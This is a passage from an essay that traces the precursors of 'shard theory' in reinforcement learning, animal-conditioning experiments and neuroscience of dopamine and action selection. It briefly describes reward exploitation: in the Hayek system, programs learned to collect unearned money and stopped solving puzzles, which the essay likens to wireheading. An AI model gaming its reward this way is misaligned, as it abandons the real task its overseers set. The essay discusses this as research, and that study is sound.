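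Hayek had to copy a stack of coloured blocks and received a reward only for a finished copy. After training on small problems, it solved almost all random problems with stacks 200 blocks high, while the competing methods solved stacks of at most 8 blocks. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

Baum and Durdanovic argued that classifier systems had never learned to chain rules together on interesting problems because all the rules active at the moment of reward share it. A rule can therefore profit just by being active then, even if it makes the system perform worse. In the juice example, a rule for kicking a leg could take a share of the reward for every sip. Hayek prevents this by letting only one program act at a time and giving it the whole reward. Udell's crude credit assignment has the same weakness as Holland's system. Repetition may eliminate random twitches,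 but not a useless movement that reliably accompanies the juice.

Hayek doesn't support the reward claim. When Baum and Durdanovic changed the rules to let programs gain money that nobody had paid, the system learned to exploit this and stopped solving the puzzles. Programs succeed by collecting payments, and the system keeps generating variants until some find an easier source of money. This is much like wireheading by a learner that explores widely.

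### Options

In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) studied choices between courses of action that take many steps, which they called options. An option has a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. For example, an option for opening a door can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the door is open. A higher-level policy then chooses the next option.

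Sutton and colleagues showed that an agent can do better than its original plan by interrupting an option when the plan's estimates are higher for switching than for continuing. They also introduced methods for learning about an option from fragments of its execution, and used subgoals to improve the options.

A reader of the 2022 essay pointed to this framework and presumed that Pope and Turner used the word "option" in a similar sense. Options resemble shards mainly in that both apply in particular contexts. But a shard can be more or less active, while an option is either available or not. The higher-level policy compares options and runs one at a time, whereas shards bid, and several can influence the same decision.

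### What shards would be bidding for

Pope and Turner's account of bidding names none of these programs. Turner had written a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning and may well have known about options, but that doesn't show the bidding claim came from them. On this evidence, the programs anticipated shard theory rather than influenced it. Holland's system is the closest match, because reward strengthens its rules, which are much simpler than agents and compete to influence behaviour.

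Humphrys's system has no shared planner. Its learners compete to have the body execute their actions, and neuroscientists describe action selection in the basal ganglia in similar terms. In shard theory, shards bid on plans, using a shared world model. The foraging robot's food learner could not sense the nest, so it could never learn that dropping food there would let it collect more. A food shard with access to a shared world model could support a trip to the nest because it would lead to more food.

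How much the shards share is uncertain. Turner guessed that even advanced shards would have no private world models. A reader objected that memories are stored in physically separate networks, so the memory of tasting juice may be a small world model that contains nothing about saying thank you. If so, shards are more like Humphrys's learners than Pope and Turner suggested.

Hayek's programs look ahead before they bid, but each runs its own simulation, and the designers supply the rules of the puzzle. A recent successor, *Economy of Minds* (2026), gives all the bidders the same language model but different prompts. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, one group's accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 15.9 to 57 per cent. *Economy of Minds* is too recent to be an ancestor of shard theory, but it combines bidding with shared knowledge in a working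 program.

Bids in Holland's, Humphrys's and Baum's systems depend on estimates of future reward, so a rule that stops earning will soon bid less. But Turner told a reader that shards usually don't predict reward and that past rewards only shaped them.

Shard theory also has no bidding rule, as Chan pointed out, and the older programs show that the choice of rule can matter a lot. When Baum and Durdanovic let each program in Hayek win with a probability proportional to its bid, instead of always choosing the highest bidder, the system never solved problems with more than six blocks. In Pope and Turner's example, a baby who wants both juice and company would go for only one of them if the strongest bid wins, but she might take the juice over to the adult if the bids add up, even if neither shard ranks that plan first.

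## Experiments on habit, reinforcement and context

Holland and Humphrys could look up exactly what a reward had strengthened in their programs. Since the 1890s, psychologists who train animals have had to infer this from behaviour. Their experiments bear mainly on shard theory's claims about context, reinforcement and world models.

### Cats, pigeons and the law of effect

Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, shut hungry cats in wooden boxes with food outside. A cat could open the door with a simple action, such as pulling a loop or stepping on a pedal. At first it would usually claw and bite at everything until it hit the release by accident. Thorndike then put it back and timed its next escape. One cat took 160 seconds the first time and about 7 seconds after two dozen attempts. Because the times fell gradually and unevenly, Thorndike concluded that the cats had dropped the useless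 movements and kept the successful one, without working out how the door opened.

In 1911 Thorndike stated this as the law of effect. If an animal makes several responses to a situation, the ones that quickly lead to satisfaction become "more firmly connected with the situation", so the animal is more likely to repeat them when the situation recurs. The law already includes the situation, the reward and the strengthened tendency that make up a value in shard theory, so it anticipates the theory's claims about context and reinforcement. But it covers only movements, whereas in shard theory reward can also strengthen thoughts.

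The law also contains part of the reward claim. Satisfaction strengthens the connection between the box and the movement, but the cat doesn't need to learn anything about satisfaction, or even about the food. On this account, a well-trained cat isn't trying to get fish when it pulls the loop. In shard theory, the learner also need not pursue reward, but the baby in its example does come to want juice.

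B. F. Skinner replaced the puzzle box with a chamber in which a rat presses a lever, or a pigeon pecks a key, for food. In 1943 he and two colleagues wanted a pigeon to knock a wooden ball down a toy bowling alley. They waited to reward it for hitting the ball, but it didn't, so they gave it food just for looking at the ball, and then only for movements increasingly like a swipe. Within minutes the pigeon was sending the ball all over the box. Skinner called this method shaping, and reward shaping in reinforcement learning takes its name from it.

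Pope and Turner mention shaping in a footnote, which shows some contact with Skinner's tradition but not how much they took from it. The term "reinforcement schedules" in Udell's overview also comes from Skinner's work. Shaping is an early version of the design claim, about behaviour instead of values. A trainer who chooses the order of rewards can get an animal to do something it would probably never have tried otherwise.

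Skinner also studied what he called discriminative stimuli, which signal when a response will be rewarded. Thrailkill, Trask and colleagues (2018), in *Stimulus Control of Actions and Habits*, rewarded rats for pressing a lever only while a tone was on. The rats came to press about 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and at most 10 times a minute without it. Animals also respond to signals that resemble the original one. In 1956 Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish trained pigeons to peck at a key lit in one colour and then showed them others. The more a colour differed from the original, the less the pigeons pecked. These experiments show the context claim in its simplest form, and the pigeon experiment also measures how similar the circumstances have to be.

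### Learning a maze without food

Edward Tolman thought that rats learned more than connections between situations and movements. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with fourteen choice points, once a day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found none until the eleventh day. Up to then, the third group had made many more errors than the group that always got food, but on the twelfth day it made about as few.

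One meal could hardly have caused this sudden improvement by strengthening the movements before it, because the run that led to the first meal was still full of wrong turns, and the meal would have strengthened those too. Tolman inferred that the rats had learned the layout while wandering and used it once they had a reason to. He called this latent learning. The experiment doesn't prove that they learned without any reward, since getting out of the maze may have been mildly rewarding, but the sudden improvement is still hard to explain without something like a map.

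In Pope and Turner's story, the baby also learns about the room by predicting what she will see, before this knowledge helps her get juice. About ninety years earlier, Tolman had separated learning about the world from the reward that prompts its use.

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* traces the modern division between two kinds of behaviour to these early maze studies. Rats often paused at a junction and looked down each path, and they did this less as they gained experience, which suggested that a map controlled their choices at first and habit took over later. But it is difficult to control what a rat sees in a maze, and the paper notes that rats may have special abilities for navigation. Researchers therefore looked for a test that did not involve navigation.

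### Making the food aversive

The test they settled on is called outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, published in 1981, used it on hungry rats in three steps:

1. The rat learns to press a lever for one kind of food. It also gets a second food without having to do anything for it.
2. Away from the lever, the rat eats one of the two foods and then gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. It soon refuses that food.
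3. The rat goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

The last step has to take place without food. If pellets still came, the rat could learn at the lever that pressing now leads to something disgusting, and the law of effect would explain why it stopped. Without pellets, the rat can press less only if it remembers which food the lever used to produce and knows that it no longer wants that food. In the classic result, obtained with sucrose pellets, rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than rats averse to the free food. Illness alone doesn't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill.

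Adams then varied the amount of training in a 1982 paper. Rats that had earned about 100 pellets pressed less after the devaluation, while those that had earned about 500 kept pressing for food they would have refused to eat. Researchers in this field call the first behaviour goal-directed and the second a habit.

Goal-directed pressing supports the world-model claim because it depends on something the rat represents but cannot currently see. It doesn't show whether the rat wants the pellet or the pleasant taste, because illness spoils both. A 1992 experiment by Bernard Balleine bears more directly on how the value forms. He trained rats that were not hungry to press for an unfamiliar food and then tested them hungry, again without delivering any food. Hunger made them press more only if they had already eaten that food while hungry. Apparently a rat has to eat a food while hungry to learn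 how good it is in that state, and it then uses this knowledge to decide what to do. This closely matches Pope and Turner's account of how a baby comes to value juice.

Habit formation depends on more than the amount of training. Animals form habits more readily when food becomes available after an interval of time than when it depends on the number of presses. With the time interval, pressing faster earns little extra food. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reviewed experiments from his laboratory that point to another factor. About 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit when the lever is always available. But when food was available only during 30-second tones, rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses.

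Predictability turned out to make the difference. In these experiments, only about half the tones had led to food. When Thrailkill and colleagues let rats earn a pellet during every tone, the rats formed a habit, even though they earned no more pellets overall than rats that got food in half the tones. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the result is predictable.

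| Experiment | Training | Did rats press less after devaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | About 100 rewarded presses | Yes |
| Adams | About 500 rewarded presses | No |
| Bouton's laboratory, lever always available | About 360 rewarded presses | No |
| Thrailkill and colleagues, food in half the tones | About 1,054 rewarded presses | Yes |

*On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports an even longer experiment, in which rats earned alcohol on average with every third press. Even after at least 100 sessions, they pressed less if they had just drunk alcohol, although individual rats varied a lot. The result fits the older finding that rewards based on the number of presses are slow to produce habits.

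This complicates the reinforcement claim. In an update rule with a baseline, like the one Williams described, a fully expected reward produces no update. Yet rats form habits when the reward has become predictable, which is when these updates should be shrinking. The habit may have formed earlier and begun to control behavior only as attention declined. Either way, the sum of past rewards would not have predicted which rats ended up with habits.

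### A change of surroundings

In his experiments, Bouton changes the context by moving a rat to another part of the laboratory, into a chamber that looks, smells and feels different. In *Contextual Control of Discriminated Operant Behavior*, Bouton, Todd and León did this with rats that had learned to press a lever or pull a chain when they saw a light or heard a tone. The rats responded less to the same signal in the new chamber.

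Surroundings also affect whether a response that has died out comes back. If a lever stops delivering food, a rat eventually stops pressing it, a process called extinction. But a rat that learns to press in chamber A and stops in chamber B will start again when it returns to A. It will also press again, though usually less, in a chamber C where it has never pressed before. Bouton calls this the renewal effect, and *A fundamental role for context in instrumental learning and extinction* (Bouton and Todd, 2014) reviews the evidence for it. Extinction seems to leave the original learning in place and add something that suppresses it, mainly where the extinction took place. If shards work the same way, withholding a reward would suppress a shard in those circumstances without removing it.

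Learned behaviours differ in how much they depend on context. In *Contextual control of instrumental actions and habits*, Thrailkill and Bouton (2014) compared rats with a little training and rats with a lot. Moving the rats to another chamber weakened habitual lever pressing more than goal-directed pressing.

Steinfeld and Bouton later tested this differently. They gave rats a little training in chamber A and then enough in chamber B to form a habit. After the rats had become averse to the food, they kept pressing the lever in B but cut back in A. Another group also cut back when tested in a third chamber, where they had not been trained. Outside the chamber where the habit had formed, pressing again depended on whether the rats wanted the food. Bouton's laboratory also restored goal-directed behaviour without moving the rats, by switching the type of pellet for one session or by giving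 them unexpected food in the home cage before the test.

This poses a difficulty for the context claim, because pressing a lever to get a food you want is much more like having a value than pressing it automatically, yet it depends less on context. A shard theorist could reply that the relevant context for a planning shard is internal, such as being hungry or thinking of pellets. That reply is reasonable and fits the story of the baby and the juice behind her, but counting internal states as context means the claim rules out less. The rat experiments support a specific version of the claim for habits and only a looser one for anything resembling a value.

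### Trying to give people habits

People do seem to have habits. Bouton describes driving to the laboratory and realising on the way that it was Sunday and he had meant to go to the grocery store. But it is much harder to produce a habit in the laboratory by training people for longer.

The first apparent success came in 2009, when Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for M&Ms and Fritos, some for one day and others for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while people with three days kept pressing.

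*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five attempts, made between 2011 and 2016, to produce habits through extra training. All five failed. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists, practising either twice or 33 times with each warning signal. When the experimenters disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, the students mostly stopped responding to the signal for that side. Their responses fell by 74 percentage points on average, compared with 2 for the side still connected. The longer training made no reliable difference.

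A version with loud noises and up to 96 practice trials per signal gave a similar result, as did a game in which some coins lost their value. The last two experiments repeated Tricomi's as closely as possible. In the New York experiment, people with three days of training had pressed the keys 8,642 times on average, compared with 1,897 for people with one day, but the devaluation affected both groups about equally. Each experiment alone gave only weak to moderate statistical evidence against an effect of training. The failure of all five is more convincing, particularly the failure of the two that copied the original.

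Two more groups, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, repeated Tricomi's experiment and also found no effect of training. But many of their participants kept pressing for the supposedly unwanted snack after just one day, and the researchers concluded that the task produced habits so quickly that further training made no difference. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected a simpler explanation: people who keep pressing may still want the snack, perhaps to eat later.

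They replaced the snacks with gold bars and diamonds that were worth money. After one or three days of training, they told participants that one of the two would now cost them money. Most of the 107 participants clearly cut back on it, and the amount of training again did not significantly affect how much they cut back. The group that adapted most included 77 per cent of the people with three days of training and 56 per cent of those with one day. People who adapted less tended to rate the devalued treasure more highly, as if they had misunderstood or ignored the warning.

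That last correlation was modest (0.32), so poor devaluation probably doesn't explain every case. But the correlation does make habits after a single day look much less likely. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a different test, in which a response that used to earn a reward now prevents it. Someone acting out of habit should keep responding anyway. This test didn't detect habits either.

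These results don't rule out that training leaves habits behind. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to experiments that reveal habits by forcing people to respond very quickly. The same people choose correctly when they have more time. A likely explanation is that the trained responses are there but people can usually override them. Another explanation, from Bouton, is that the participants formed habits but something in the procedure switched them back to goal-directed behavior. Both explanations are compatible with shard theory, in which a planner can outweigh a reflex, but the theory doesn't specify how long the planner needs.

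### One mechanism or two

Most researchers in this field divide learned behaviour into habits and goal-directed actions. A habit connects circumstances to a response, while a goal-directed action depends on knowing what the response will produce and wanting it at the time. The counterparts in reinforcement learning are model-free learning, which stores what has worked, and model-based learning, which predicts consequences. Some models add an arbitrator that selects which one controls behaviour. Neuroscientists have linked the two to different brain circuits. Pope and Turner, by contrast, describe the baby progressing from reflexes to planning through a single process, strengthening by reward.

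The most obvious problem is that the baby starts with a reflex and learns to plan last, whereas rats start out goal-directed and form habits later. Both sequences can be right, because the baby builds her first world model over months, while an adult rat already has one when it first encounters the lever. But then the rat experiments aren't evidence for the baby's sequence, and the theory has to explain how plans turn back into reflexes. Bouton's results also show that the habit doesn't simply replace the goal-directed behaviour, which remains after the habit forms.

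Devaluation is harder still to explain by strengthening alone. The rat presses less at the start of the test, before anything that happens at the lever could weaken its pressing, so it must be combining two things it learned separately. Shard theory can explain this only by relying on the world model and the planner, and the world model comes from self-supervised learning, not from reward. The theory unifies how reward shapes behaviour, but it still needs a separate process for learning about the world, as Tolman's did.

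But the usual division also has critics. Researchers generally identify a habit by the animal's failure to respond to devaluation, which, as *Stimulus control of habits* points out, treats a null result as proof. A weak experiment could therefore make a goal-directed action look like a habit, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think this happened with the snacks.

*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* treats the difference between goal-directed and habitual action as a matter of degree. A man who drinks beer after work to get drunk would accept a different drink with the same effect. If he drinks out of habit, his drinking depends more on the time and place than on the result. Other researchers have gone further and proposed that goals drive all human action. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) disagree, and describe a professor who follows his usual route across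 campus to a blocked entrance. They say the familiar surroundings triggered the walk, and he began acting on a goal only when he noticed the barrier.

*Hierarchical Action Control* argues that habits and plans work together instead of competing. Part of its evidence comes from rats that had learned two actions, each for a different food, and had then stopped performing both. After getting a free piece of one food, the rats resumed the action that had earned it. Food can evidently serve as a cue as well as a goal, so a habit can be one step in a larger plan. This fits shard theory better than strict competition between two controllers would, because the baby in shard theory's example could use her existing reflexes in her plans.

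The idea that plans can arise from habits is also much older than shard theory. In *Goal attraction and directing ideas conceived as habit phenomena* (1931), Clark Hull argued that a rat on its way to food makes small anticipatory movements, such as slight chewing, and that the sensations these produce become cues for the next step. A chain of simple connections could then look purposeful. Hull's account had no world model in Pope and Turner's sense, but he was already trying to explain goals with the same kind of connections that explain reflexes.

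### Whether shard theory is behaviourism renamed

Shard theory has enough in common with behaviourism to raise the question of whether it is the same theory under a new name. Both explain an individual's behaviour by past rewards and present circumstances, and both imply that a trainer should be able to use these to influence it. Skinner even treated thinking as behaviour that reinforcement could affect, which puts his view closer to shard theory than his reputation suggests.

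Skinner wanted to predict behaviour from an animal's history and surroundings without appealing to representations inside its head, but Pope and Turner need those representations because shards would have no plans to bid on without a world model. Tolman, though a behaviourist, had also used such representations, explaining rats' behaviour by internal maps that they used to get what they wanted. Shard theory is therefore much closer to Tolman than to Skinner. It adds the idea that several influences built by reward compete to steer a shared planner, which none of these experiments tested.

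*Shard theory: is it true for humans?* (2024), which compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience, reaches a harsher conclusion. It argues that shard theory describes the contextual side of conditioning but doesn't properly explain deliberate control, such as when someone on a diet stops reaching for juice and takes water. This criticism is only partly fair, since a shard for health could bid against reaching for the juice. A better objection in the same article is that people pick up many of their long-term aims from what others tell them or by imitation. The juice story doesn't explain why a child wants to be an astronaut after reading a book.

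The article also expresses doubt that the reward system can control what becomes conscious, which a juice shard would have to do to bring up memories of juice at useful moments. But it describes an experiment in which people searched a screen for coloured circles, some of which earned them money, and the colours that had earned money came to capture their attention. Attention and consciousness may not be the same, but the experiment makes it plausible that past rewards affect what a planner considers.

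Pope and Turner expressly left learned reinforcers, a central topic of this field, out of their main essay. Learned reinforcers are things that become rewarding because they have led to other rewards. Skinner found that rats would press a lever just to hear a click that used to come before food. In 1936 John Wolfe showed that chimpanzees would work for poker chips that they could exchange for grapes. Money is the most familiar human example, and the gold bars in the 2026 experiment worked only because people had learned to want money.

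Learned reinforcers matter for the reinforcement claim, in which inborn circuits supply the reward. The sugar arrives within seconds of the baby's grab, so credit assignment only has to connect events that are close in time. A student may wait years for the benefits of a good mark, and it is much easier to explain why the student keeps studying if the mark is itself rewarding. But then a person's rewards depend partly on what they have already learned, so two people with the same inborn circuits and the same experiences from now on could still come to value different things.

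## Brain recordings and circuit models of reward and choice

Skinner's rats pressed a lever to hear a click because the click used to come before food. Later recordings from single brain cells in monkeys suggested how a signal like this could start to act as a reward. These midbrain cells release dopamine, a chemical messenger, in many other parts of the brain. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) explained the cells' activity with an algorithm from reinforcement learning.

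### Juice, a light and a missing reward

In one experiment, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. At first, most of its dopamine cells fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells fired well below their usual rate at the moment when the juice should have come.

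The same juice produced a burst in an untrained monkey and nothing in a trained one, so the cells were not reporting how good the juice was. Schultz and colleagues proposed that they signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected:

> prediction error = reward now + discount × new prediction of future reward − previous prediction

Suppose the juice is worth 1, the discount is 1 (so later rewards count in full), and half of each error at the time of the juice is added to the prediction attached to the light. The monkey can't tell when the light will come on, so its prediction just before the light stays at 0.

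| Trial | Prediction attached to the light | Error at the light | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After long training | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After long training, no juice | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Once the light produces a positive error, it can strengthen whatever the animal did to make the light appear, as the juice once did. On this account, inborn circuits supply an animal's first rewards, and learned predictions supply many of the later ones.

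The dopamine signal carries little detail about the reward. A morsel of apple and a drop of juice produced the same response, and Schultz and colleagues warned that an animal relying on this signal alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. Something else in the brain has to register what the reward was. In shard theory, a juice shard is about juice because of the computations that were running when the reward arrived, not because of the reward itself.

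Schultz and colleagues also mention older experiments in which rats pressed a bar to make an electrode stimulate pathways connected with dopamine cells, and often chose this over food and sex. This is wireheading in a real animal, and REINFORCE would predict it for a learner that had already found the bar by chance. The experiments therefore don't show whether an animal that foresaw the effects of pressing the bar would avoid it.

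### Actors and critics

In an actor-critic system, the prediction error trains both the critic, which learns to predict future reward, and the actor, which stores the policy. When an action leads to a positive error, the critic raises its prediction for that situation and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action there. The actor's update is close to REINFORCE, with the critic's prediction as the baseline.

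The critic makes credit assignment much more precise than Udell's rule of strengthening everything from the last thirty seconds. A rat in a maze may take a wrong turn many steps before it reaches the dead end. If the critic has learned a value of 0.8 for the correct path and 0.3 for the wrong one, the wrong turn immediately produces an error of −0.5, which the actor can use to weaken that choice.

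*Multiplicity of control in the basal ganglia* (Bornstein and Daw, 2011) describes a common view that places the actor in the upper (dorsal) part of the striatum and the critic in the lower (ventral) part. The striatum is a large structure deep in the brain that receives much of the dopamine. Evidence from rodents with brain damage and from human brain imaging fits this division. Byrnes's writing on brain-like AI also uses an actor-critic model, so shard theory's developers had at least indirect access to this research.

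Turner's remark that shards usually don't predict reward fits the actor, which can work without representing reward. The critic, however, only predicts reward. If its predictions are used only to train the actor, they are consistent with Turner's claim that trained agents generally don't pursue reward. But Schultz and colleagues suggested that the predictions could also guide choices directly. They simulated a creature in an arena with coloured blocks that contained different amounts of reward. The creature could look from place to place, find the direction in which its predicted reward rose, and go that way. An animal that chooses like this comes much closer to pursuing reward than Turner expected trained agents to.

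### When the planner gives way to habit

A stored prediction of reward cannot explain why a rat presses a lever less after the food has become aversive, because nothing has happened at the lever to change the prediction. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan gave a simulated rat two controllers. The model-free controller stores one number for each action in each situation, the predicted reward, with no record of which food the reward was. The model-based controller works through the consequences of actions, for example that pressing the lever delivers a pellet and that going to the food tray then gets it. It calculates the value of an action when the rat is choosing, so it can take account of the rat's new aversion.

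Each controller also estimates the uncertainty of its values. For each action, the rat uses the value with the lower uncertainty, even if the other value is higher. If the planner's value for a press is 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.02, and the stored value is 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.03, the rat uses 0.6.

Early in training, the planner's estimates are more certain than the stored values, because a single observation changes its estimates for every action that leads to that point. The same information reaches the stored values one step at a time, much as credit moves back along Holland's bucket brigade. But every extra step of planning adds error. After long training, the simulated rat therefore used stored values for the lever press, two steps from the food, while still planning its visit to the tray, one step away. When two actions led to two different foods, the rat had less experience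 with each and kept planning. Real rats show a similar pattern, although Daw and colleagues found the evidence about the tray less persuasive.

Brain damage can impair one of the two controllers and leave the other working. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum keep adjusting to the food's value even after long training, whereas rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex act out of habit after only moderate training.

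The simulated rat can plan so early because, unlike the baby Pope and Turner describe, it starts with a complete list of possible situations and only has to learn which leads to which.

In Daw and colleagues' model, both controllers estimate the same quantity, future reward, and differ only in how they do so. The bidding claim describes a different kind of competition, in which a shard for juice and a shard for company would favour different outcomes, and both would have to influence the planner. But Daw and colleagues gave an exact rule for settling disagreements, which shard theory lacks.

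### Bids in the basal ganglia

Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures that includes the striatum, select between behaviours that serve competing needs. For example, an animal can feed, drink or flee, but not at the same time. Each behaviour has a salience, or urgency, which depends partly on the animal's surroundings and partly on internal states such as thirst.

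By default, the basal ganglia inhibit the brain's movement centres. A brain system that could control movement sends its command towards the muscles and a copy to the basal ganglia. The overall intensity of activity in the copy may represent the command's salience, which would let hunger and fear compete on the same scale. The basal ganglia then lift the inhibition on the most salient command and keep the others blocked. Part of the evidence comes from rats given a drug that removed some of this inhibition. They seemed unable to stop themselves turning towards anything that touched their whiskers and, if possible, biting it.

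A central selector also reduces the number of connections the brain needs. If each of 20 systems inhibited all the others directly, the brain would need 380 connections, but with a central selector it would need 40.

Redgrave and colleagues describe the competitors as "bidding", and their model resembles shard theory in other ways too. Information about context can raise or lower a command's salience. The relative strength of the inputs probably comes from evolution and, within an individual's life, from reinforcement learning. Commands can compete for limited cognitive resources as well as muscles. Redgrave and colleagues also discuss the problem of Pope and Turner's baby, who keeps turning back and forth between juice and company. They call this dithering, and suggest that the brain prevents it with feedback that boosts whichever command is winning, whereas the baby has to learn to avoid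 it.

Unlike shard theory, Redgrave's proposal leaves no room for compromise, because the selector gives the winner full control and prevents the losers from distorting its behaviour. The competitors also propose their own actions, as Humphrys's learners do, instead of bidding on a shared planner's plans. *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia*, by Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave, later turned the proposal into a working model, with one pathway that selects actions and another that regulates the selection.

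The neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet gave a popular account of this research in his book *The Hungry Brain*, using the lamprey, a parasitic fish, as his example. Slate Star Codex's *Guyenet On Motivation* (2018) quotes the account at length. Lampreys split from the line leading to mammals about 560 million years ago, but their basal ganglia are organised in much the same way. Each region of the lamprey's pallium, the counterpart of the human cortex, is responsible for one behaviour, such as tracking prey or fleeing. Each region sends the striatum a bid whose strength depends on the fish's surroundings and internal state, and the fish carries out the behaviour with the strongest bid. When a predator is near, the bid to flee is strong and the bid to build a nest is weak, so the fish flees.

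In Guyenet's account, dopamine also affects behaviour without learning, because it makes the striatum more sensitive to all the bids. Too little dopamine can leave an animal almost motionless. Jim, a former miner whose symptoms pointed to damage in these circuits, would sit or stand still until someone prompted him. His doctors gave him a drug that increases dopamine signalling.

A reader of the 2022 essay found shard theory "shockingly similar" to Guyenet's description and suggested that Pope and Turner might have independently rediscovered a known theory. Pope and Turner do not appear to have drawn on the lamprey research, so it is best treated as an anticipation of shard theory's claim about bidding. The reader also thought the agreement made shard theory more likely to be right, but it supports only the part about competition. Mating and fleeing could be inborn in a lamprey, and its bids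 select movements, not plans. Guyenet's account of humans is closer to shard theory, because people have many more options and can learn new ones.

Slate Star Codex also speculated about why writing a term paper takes more willpower than going for a walk, and this idea resembles shard theory more than the lamprey example does. The brain might start with a high prior probability that a walk is a reasonable plan, because earlier walks were enjoyable, and a low one for the paper, because every earlier paper was miserable. Dopamine would then represent how confident the cortex is in its case for writing the paper. The post calls this a crazy idea that took about thirty seconds to think of, but it combined bids, past reinforcement and predictive processing four years before Pope and Turner did.

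### Predictive processing and active inference

A critic on LessWrong argued that hardly any of shard theory's true claims were original and that most had already appeared elsewhere, mainly in work on predictive processing and active inference.

In predictive processing, the higher levels of the brain's world model predict the activity of lower levels, which send back the errors. The brain gives more weight to errors it treats as reliable, a weighting researchers call precision. In a dark room, for example, errors from the eyes count for less, and a person relies more on memory of where the furniture is.

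Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed with various colleagues, applies the same idea to action. The brain can correct an error either by changing its prediction or by changing the world. A person's brain in some sense expects the body to have enough water, and drinking makes this true. A preference is therefore a kind of expectation, and the theory needs no separate reward signal. The agent compares the outcomes that each plan would probably bring with the outcomes it prefers. It also favours plans that are likely to resolve uncertainty. Leaving this second part aside, a plan's score is:

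> mismatch = sum over outcomes of: probability under the plan × natural logarithm of (probability under the plan ÷ preferred probability)

The agent picks the plan with the lowest score. Suppose its preferred probabilities are 0.9 for getting juice and 0.1 for getting none. Turning round leads to juice 80 per cent of the time and scores 0.04, while staying put leads to juice 20 per cent of the time and scores 1.36, so the agent turns round. A plan certain to lead to juice would score 0.11, slightly worse than the 80 per cent plan, because the agent tries to match its expectations rather than get as much juice as possible. A modeller can largely remove this oddity by setting the preferred probability of juice very close to 1.

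Active inference already includes much of the world-model claim, since an agent can have preferences about anything in its model, including things it cannot see. It also has a shared planner that judges plans by their predicted results. Precision is one way context can matter, because it gives an expectation more weight in some situations than in others. But active inference has much less in common with the reinforcement claim. The usual examples start with preferences that evolution supplied, such as for a normal body temperature. Agents can learn new preferences from what they often experience, but this doesn't happen through an inborn reward strengthening the computations that came before it.

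Shard theory and active inference also differ on reward. Turner expects reward to shape an agent that then pursues things other than reward, and he says reward does not measure how good outcomes are. Active inference does not need reward as a separate quantity. It represents preferences as probabilities, and these measure how good outcomes are. Some versions of active inference treat dopamine as a signal of confidence.

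The critic's charge is therefore fairly strong for the claim about world models and weaker for the claims about reinforcement and reward. Predictive processing is also a documented source for the idea that the brain learns by predicting its own input, since CHAI's notice named it as one of shard theory's starting points. The same may not be true of the rest of active inference.

### What dopamine teaches

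Research published since the shard theory essays has mostly continued to treat dopamine as a signal that changes the learner rather than as a measure of how good an outcome is. This favours shard theory's claim about reward. The same research gives less support to the simpler idea that dopamine strengthens whatever an animal has just done.

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, gave thirsty mice sweetened water one second after a short tone ended. The water came regardless of what a mouse did, but a mouse that was already licking could collect it sooner. A REINFORCE-like model, which adjusted behaviour directly, fitted the data from nine mice better than a model that learned how much reward to expect.

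The researchers then stimulated dopamine cells as the water arrived, roughly doubling the natural response. In one group they did this only on trials when the mouse had licked before the water came, and in another only when it hadn't. If dopamine strengthened the preceding action, the first group should have learned to lick more in advance. Instead, those mice licked less than untreated mice, while the second group licked more.

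Coddington and colleagues concluded that dopamine sets the size of an update and that some other signal sets its direction. A mouse that licks before the water arrives already collects it about as fast as it can, so most deviations from what it expects are for the worse. If the error on such a trial is −0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the tendency to lick early changes by −0.02. Extra dopamine that doubles the learning rate makes this change −0.04, so the tendency falls faster. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020) had already described theories in which dopamine signals the size of an error but not its sign.

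Much stronger stimulation had the opposite effect and increased early licking. Stimulation of this strength is common in the field, so some older evidence that dopamine reinforces actions may come from unnaturally large doses. The stimulated groups had only four to six mice each, which is a reason to wait for replications. If the result holds, it supports Turner's view that learning adjusts a policy directly, but not the idea that dopamine reinforces the actions before it. Turner had already withdrawn the same claim about reward in general.

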